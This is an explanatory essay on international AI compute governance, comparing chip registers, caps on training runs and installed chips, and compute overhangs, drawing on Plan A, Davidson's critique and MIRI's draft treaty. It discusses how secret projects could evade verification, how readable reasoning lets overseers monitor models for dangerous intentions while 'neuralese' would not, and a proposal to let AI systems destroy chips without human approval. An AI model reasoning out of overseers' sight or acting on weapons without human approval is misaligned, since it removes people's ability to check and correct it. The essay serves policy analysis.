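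A register would begin with governments declaring their chips. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Future chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers in known places, with the response times showing roughly how far away each chip was. This method would need better protection against tampering than current chips have, but inspectors wouldn't have to enter the building.

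Barnett points out that new chips are easier to track than old ones because so few factories make them. A register could include each chip from the day it leaves the factory. Chips that companies have already sold may have changed hands several times, and smuggled ones may have no reliable records. Some are probably in military facilities that governments won't want to open. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's range for smuggled compute in China alone differ by more than a million H100-equivalents.

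A chip register that is good enough to enforce a cap on installed chips may be useless for enforcing a low cap on individual training runs. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a tenth of the total, so the world had something like 20 million. If a register missed 1 percent of them, the real stock would be 1 percent above the cap, which is hardly a problem. But those 200,000 missing chips could complete about 6,000 runs a year at MIRI's training limit.

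To convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the regulator must also choose which arithmetic mode to compare. Chips usually run about twice as fast each time the precision of the numbers is halved. A new chip might match an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic but also have a 4-bit mode, which the H100 lacks. It would count as one H100 at 16 bits, but as about two if the regulator compares each chip's fastest mode. Erben and colleagues find that, at equal FLOP, lower precision makes only a marginal difference to capability. If developers learn to train in the faster mode, a stock measured at 16 bits can deliver almost twice as much useful computation without any new chips. The regulator would therefore have to update the conversion ratios as training methods change.

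### The smallest cluster that matters

Every chip register needs a lower limit, so that inspectors don't have to visit everyone who owns a single graphics card. MIRI's draft treaty sets it at sixteen H100-equivalents, a cluster that would take two years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP. As training methods improve, a smaller cluster can train an equally capable model in the same two years.

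| Yearly improvement in recipes | Chips needed after one year | Time until one H100 is enough |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.6-fold | 10 | 5.9 years |
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | 1.6 | 1.2 years |
| 60-fold | 0.3 | 8 months |

The lowest rate comes from experiments with small models and the others from the range of published estimates. At threefold a year, a register that begins at sixteen chips would have to include single chips after about 2.5 years (16 ÷ 3^t = 1, so t ≈ 2.5). Small clusters may run short of memory before speed, which would give inspectors somewhat longer. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters because training methods that spread one run over many sites could otherwise make the size of each site much less important.

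Lowering the legal training limit doesn't help against clusters that nobody monitors. Inspectors have to find more and smaller sites each year, and 100,000 chips that once formed 6,250 clusters of sixteen would eventually count as 100,000 separate sites. Barnett's *The Closing Window* argues that algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse, since people can't unlearn a method, and therefore concludes that a government wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research too.

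If somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model despite the caps, regulators have to monitor inference as well. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, so no inspector can confirm that every copy has been deleted. Regulators then have to count every cluster large enough to run the model, which may be only a few GPUs.

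## Capping chips or capping software: the risk when limits end

A limit on AI can end suddenly if a court strikes it down, a new government repeals it, or a country breaks a treaty. Developers can then use all the chips and recipes that accumulated while the limit was in force. The extra capability they could get from these at once is called an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring it in factors of ten of training compute. A large overhang could make progress after the limit ends faster than if there had never been a limit.

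### What each limit leaves behind

Under a per-run cap, companies can keep buying chips while researchers keep improving recipes, so both accumulate. Under a cap on installed chips, mainly recipes accumulate. Under a halt on software, companies add chips while recipes stay roughly the same.

As a rough example, suppose each limit lasts five years and the number of chips grows 2.5-fold a year where the law allows it, about the recent growth rate of sales. Under the per-run cap, recipes improve threefold a year. Under the stock cap, scarce research compute limits their total improvement over the five years to 6.5-fold, as in the growth model with β = 1.

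The overhang shortens the breakout time, which is how long a country would take to build dangerous AI after deciding to break the rules. Suppose the country starts with 2 million H100-equivalents, and the dangerous model takes 10^28 FLOP with first-year training recipes. The last column gives only the training time, with every chip working on the run at the speed MIRI assumes.

| Limit | Growth in chips | Growth in software efficiency | Training time after a breach |
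|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any, on its first day | none | none | 58 days |
| Per-run cap, after five years | 98-fold | 243-fold | 3.5 minutes |
| Installed-stock cap, after five years | none | 6.5-fold | 9 days |
| Halt on software, after five years | 98-fold | none | 14 hours |

No developer could train such a model in minutes, since it would also have to prepare data, fix faults and coordinate a huge number of chips. But a per-run cap leaves room for the largest jump when it ends, because the gains from more chips and better software multiply.

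Some of this growth is already in use when the limit ends. Under a per-run cap, developers have already been training legal models with the new recipes, so the jump comes from putting far more chips on one run. Under a stock cap there is hardly any jump, because developers already use the best recipes on all their chips and must wait for factories to deliver more. Under a halt on software, developers may already be using the extra chips for legal training runs. The danger is that somebody then moves those chips to the AI research that the law had restricted.

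Developers may also not catch up fully. AI Impacts contrasts two simple models, one in which developers return to the path they would have been on and one in which they resume at their old speed. The actual outcome would probably fall between the two. A developer would do better on a training run of 10^28 FLOP if it had done one of 10^27 FLOP the year before, and a company that hasn't been selling stronger models has less revenue to spend on the next model.

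### Plan A: slower software and more chips

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, its plan for an international deal. The plan is written as a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends what governments should do and doesn't predict that they will do it.

The two governments first put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the planners think they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. From the early 2030s, the governments let capability rise under a shared ceiling, then stop at about the level of top human experts. They then use these systems for several years to work on making stronger AI safe.

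Under Plan A, most of the growth in capability is supposed to come from chips. Companies have to publish their research, which gives them less reason to look for improvements because competitors can copy them. The countries in the deal also decide which algorithms are too dangerous to use. Compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and then more slowly. The plan caps chip production, but extremely loosely. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, quotes an American limit of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, about 250 times the world's total at the end of 2025.

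Romeo Dean, one of the plan's six writers, explains the preference for chips in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026). Inspectors can watch chips and soldiers can guard them, but a better algorithm can leak to a secret project. Dean estimates that secret projects could use 38 percent of all capability progress if companies published their research, and 7 percent if governments guarded algorithms aggressively. Plan A requires publication, so it makes sense that its writers want less of the progress to come from algorithms.

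Extra compute can also be used for safety. Many current models reason in text, which people and other AI systems can read to check for signs of dangerous intentions. A model might reason more efficiently in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read. Countries with plenty of chips could ban neuralese and use larger models with readable reasoning to reach the same capability. Dean calls this a "safety tax". If readable reasoning took ten times as much compute, for example, a tenfold increase in chips would supply it.

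Dean also wants capable AI systems to do much of the safety research, which might otherwise take people hundreds or thousands of years. A long pause at a low level of capability would lose much of that help. Dean gives a 95 percent chance of a great future if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years, 50 percent if harsh compute caps with no exemption for safety research slow AI for ten years, and 20 percent if there is no slowdown. These are one planner's guesses, and the 95 percent figure assumes that governments competently carry out a very complicated plan.

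### How much faster an explosion could be

Tom Davidson objects in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that all these chips would make a software intelligence explosion much faster if the deal broke down. The calculation uses the AI Futures Project's own assumptions:

- From 2030 to the start of 2033, compute grows by 0.7 factors of ten a year. Three years give 2.1 factors of ten, or about 100-fold.
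- From then to 2040, it grows by 0.7 in one year and about 0.2 in each of the next six. That is 1.9 factors of ten, or about another 100-fold.
- Each tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion about five times as fast. A 100-fold increase therefore makes it 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast, and a 10,000-fold increase makes it 5^4 = 625 times as fast, which Davidson rounds to 600.

An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

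The factor of five is close to the sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut in the AI Futures Model. The table also tries the ends of that simulation's range, 3.5 and 8, and the surveyed researchers' lower figure of 2.5. The result for 2040 depends heavily on which figure is right, because the calculation applies it four times:

| Speed-up per tenfold compute | Speed-up in 2033 | Speed-up in 2040 | Length in 2040 of a one-year explosion |
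|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5 | 6 | 39 | 9 days |
| 3.5 | 12 | 150 | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 25 | 625 | 14 hours |
| 8 | 64 | 4,100 | 2 hours |

Even the lowest figure leaves governments very little time. But all four depend on the same speed-up continuing over a 10,000-fold increase, and some delays don't shrink with more chips. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that if an experiment takes a week to give a result, running a thousand others at the same time won't make that result arrive sooner. Compressing a year into a day would require avoiding almost every such delay immediately. This is a good reason to doubt the 14-hour figure, though an explosion lasting a few weeks would still be dangerous.

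Unused software adds to the problem because a country that left the deal could immediately apply every published technique that the others had banned. There would also be more possible defectors. Plan A forecasts that about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

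How bad this is depends on what would have happened without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion was already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it faster can hardly make things worse. Davidson is more worried about a world where the risk of extinction was 10 percent and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, because the extra chips could make one possible.

The review in *Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether speed is a major cause of the risk. After several years of research, people should know more about making AI safe, which would lower the risk even as the extra chips raise it. People and AI systems would also have some influence over how fast the explosion went. This seems a fair objection to treating 600 times the speed as 600 times the danger. The objection is weaker if a breakdown starts a race in which nobody takes time to apply the new knowledge.

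### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

The Plan A team knew about the problem before publication, partly because Davidson had raised it in comments on a draft. Dean concedes that the added chips could easily leave the world in more danger than if nobody had slowed AI down. In response, Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction, an arrangement that lets each side destroy the other's new chips.

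The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, close to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither could defend its chips there for long. Dean expects each owner to destroy its chips when leaving so that the other side couldn't take them. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. Both countries would keep a smaller reserve in storage, in proportion to what they had before the deal.

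Davidson doubts this would work quickly enough. If inspectors needed several days to detect a violation, the explosion might be over, or the violator might have copied its new models and algorithms somewhere safe. It could also have sabotaged the shutdown mechanism or sent troops to defend the data centres.

Even with perfect detection, a government might decide against destruction. If the United States broke the deal and China responded as planned, both countries would lose their main data centres and be left with their stored reserves. Plan A gives the United States 35 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20 percent, but it splits the reserves 80 to 8. China's disadvantage would therefore grow from about 2 to 1 to 10 to 1, giving it a strong reason to keep its chips and join the race.

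The two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and many of the robots that could rebuild them. By then, these factories and robots could make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests that governments could let highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. That would prevent hesitation, but a false alarm could then wreck the world economy, and governments would have to trust AI with weapons before they had finished making it safe.

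### Fixed chips and slowly improving software

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through software. If the deal broke down, the world would have about as many chips as it had at the start. A country that wanted more would have to build the factories first.

This is close to an installed-stock cap, though it would also need some control over software, since AI researchers could make up for part of the shortage of experiments. Davidson concedes two serious drawbacks:

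- **Less readable AI.** Developers without extra chips would have to get more out of smaller models, probably with neuralese. Davidson replies that people will eventually have to learn to make such systems safe anyway, and could do it with help from weaker, more readable ones.
- **Leaks to secret projects.** Better information security would help. Governments could also favour algorithms that work only at large scale, or design software that runs badly on anything but the approved chips.

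The second drawback is the bigger problem for enforcement. Dean cites a median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute. If legal compute then grows 100-fold and the project can't hide any new chips, its share falls to 0.005 percent. If the stock of chips is fixed, the share stays at 0.5 percent, and every leaked recipe makes the hidden chips more useful.

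Better recipes could even bring ordinary computers into play. Plan A's writers estimate that training a frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the world's phones and computers, according to Astral Codex Ten, which is far too many to use in secret. If recipes improved threefold a year, 5 percent would fall to about 0.02 percent in five years. (In practice, slow connections between the devices would make this much harder.)

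Growth in compute also makes limits harder to enforce, as Dean acknowledges. To rule out 200,000 hidden chips in a stock of 20 million, inspectors have to account for 99 percent of the chips. If the stock grows 100-fold, they have to account for 99.99 percent to rule out the same number.

Commenters on Forethought's essay add that software is less predictable than hardware. Somebody might find a way for AI to learn from far less data, which would make capability rise much faster than planned. Governments would also have to agree on which research to allow, which is harder than agreeing on a number of chips.

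Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but would start with fixed chips because that is easier to reverse. If unreadable models prove impossible to trust, governments can build more data centres, although this takes time. If they start with Plan A and find that they can't detect cheating quickly, they have to destroy very valuable data centres and factories. Because nobody can withdraw a leaked algorithm, this argument is persuasive as long as the legal software stays under control.

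### MIRI's choice to keep existing chips

MIRI's proposed agreement would let existing chips remain, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge shortens the breakout time. If governments decommissioned the chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity for superintelligence, giving other countries much longer to notice and intervene.

They accept the shorter time so that people can keep using today's AI, and because governments are more likely to agree to a less burdensome plan. They are optimistic that strong verification, backed by the political will to enforce the rules, would stop a country that tried to break out.

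This leaves a large overhang of chips, which can keep growing under the draft. On MIRI's assumptions about speed, a country with 2 million H100-equivalents could perform 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in ten days, 1,700 times the legal limit for one run. MIRI's ban on research matters a lot because better recipes would otherwise add to the overhang. The country would also start with much weaker AI than Plan A's top-expert systems, so it couldn't immediately run millions of AI systems as expert researchers.

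### Overhangs that grow or decay

Calero argues that an overhang can make a slowdown fail before anyone lifts it. As chips and algorithms improve, reaching the forbidden level of capability gets cheaper, so more countries and companies can do it. The reward for breaking the rules also grows, because a violator can jump further ahead. Eventually the government has to let capability rise faster or restrict chips and research.

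A short pause is particularly likely to disappoint. After six months without large training runs, developers have more chips and better algorithms, so they quickly make up some of the lost ground. If they do this just as AI approaches dangerous capabilities, people may have less time to prepare at that stage than they would have had without the pause. The gradual slowdown that Calero prefers would continue through the dangerous period and release some of the overhang along the way.

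Growth in the overhang may slow over several years. If capability rises slowly, companies may order fewer chips, and chipmakers improve their products partly through experience and large-scale production. In the five-year example, cutting growth in chips from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year would reduce the total increase from 98-fold to less than eightfold.

Calero is unsure how strong this effect would be. AI companies are short of compute and have already committed to a lot of construction. Customers could still want more inference under a cap on training or R&D, so chip orders might hardly fall. A cap that covered inference would reduce demand much more directly.

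### A limit that never ends

AI Impacts points out that an overhang doesn't matter if a limit is stable and nobody can evade it. The calculation about faster explosions is therefore no reason to oppose a truly permanent limit.

It is hard to be confident that any limit will be permanent. Dean cites an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years. If the risk per decade stayed constant, the cumulative chance would reach 75 percent after 20 years and 97 percent after 50. The risk could instead fall over time. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* thinks reliable lie detection would make cheating much harder, but a growing overhang would make it more tempting.

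Governments can also raise a limit gradually, which allows a smaller jump on any one day than letting it expire. Calero suggests keeping a slowly rising cap on training runs until physical limits, such as the time signals take to travel between chips, make larger runs impractical. The cap could then end without a jump in the size of training runs.
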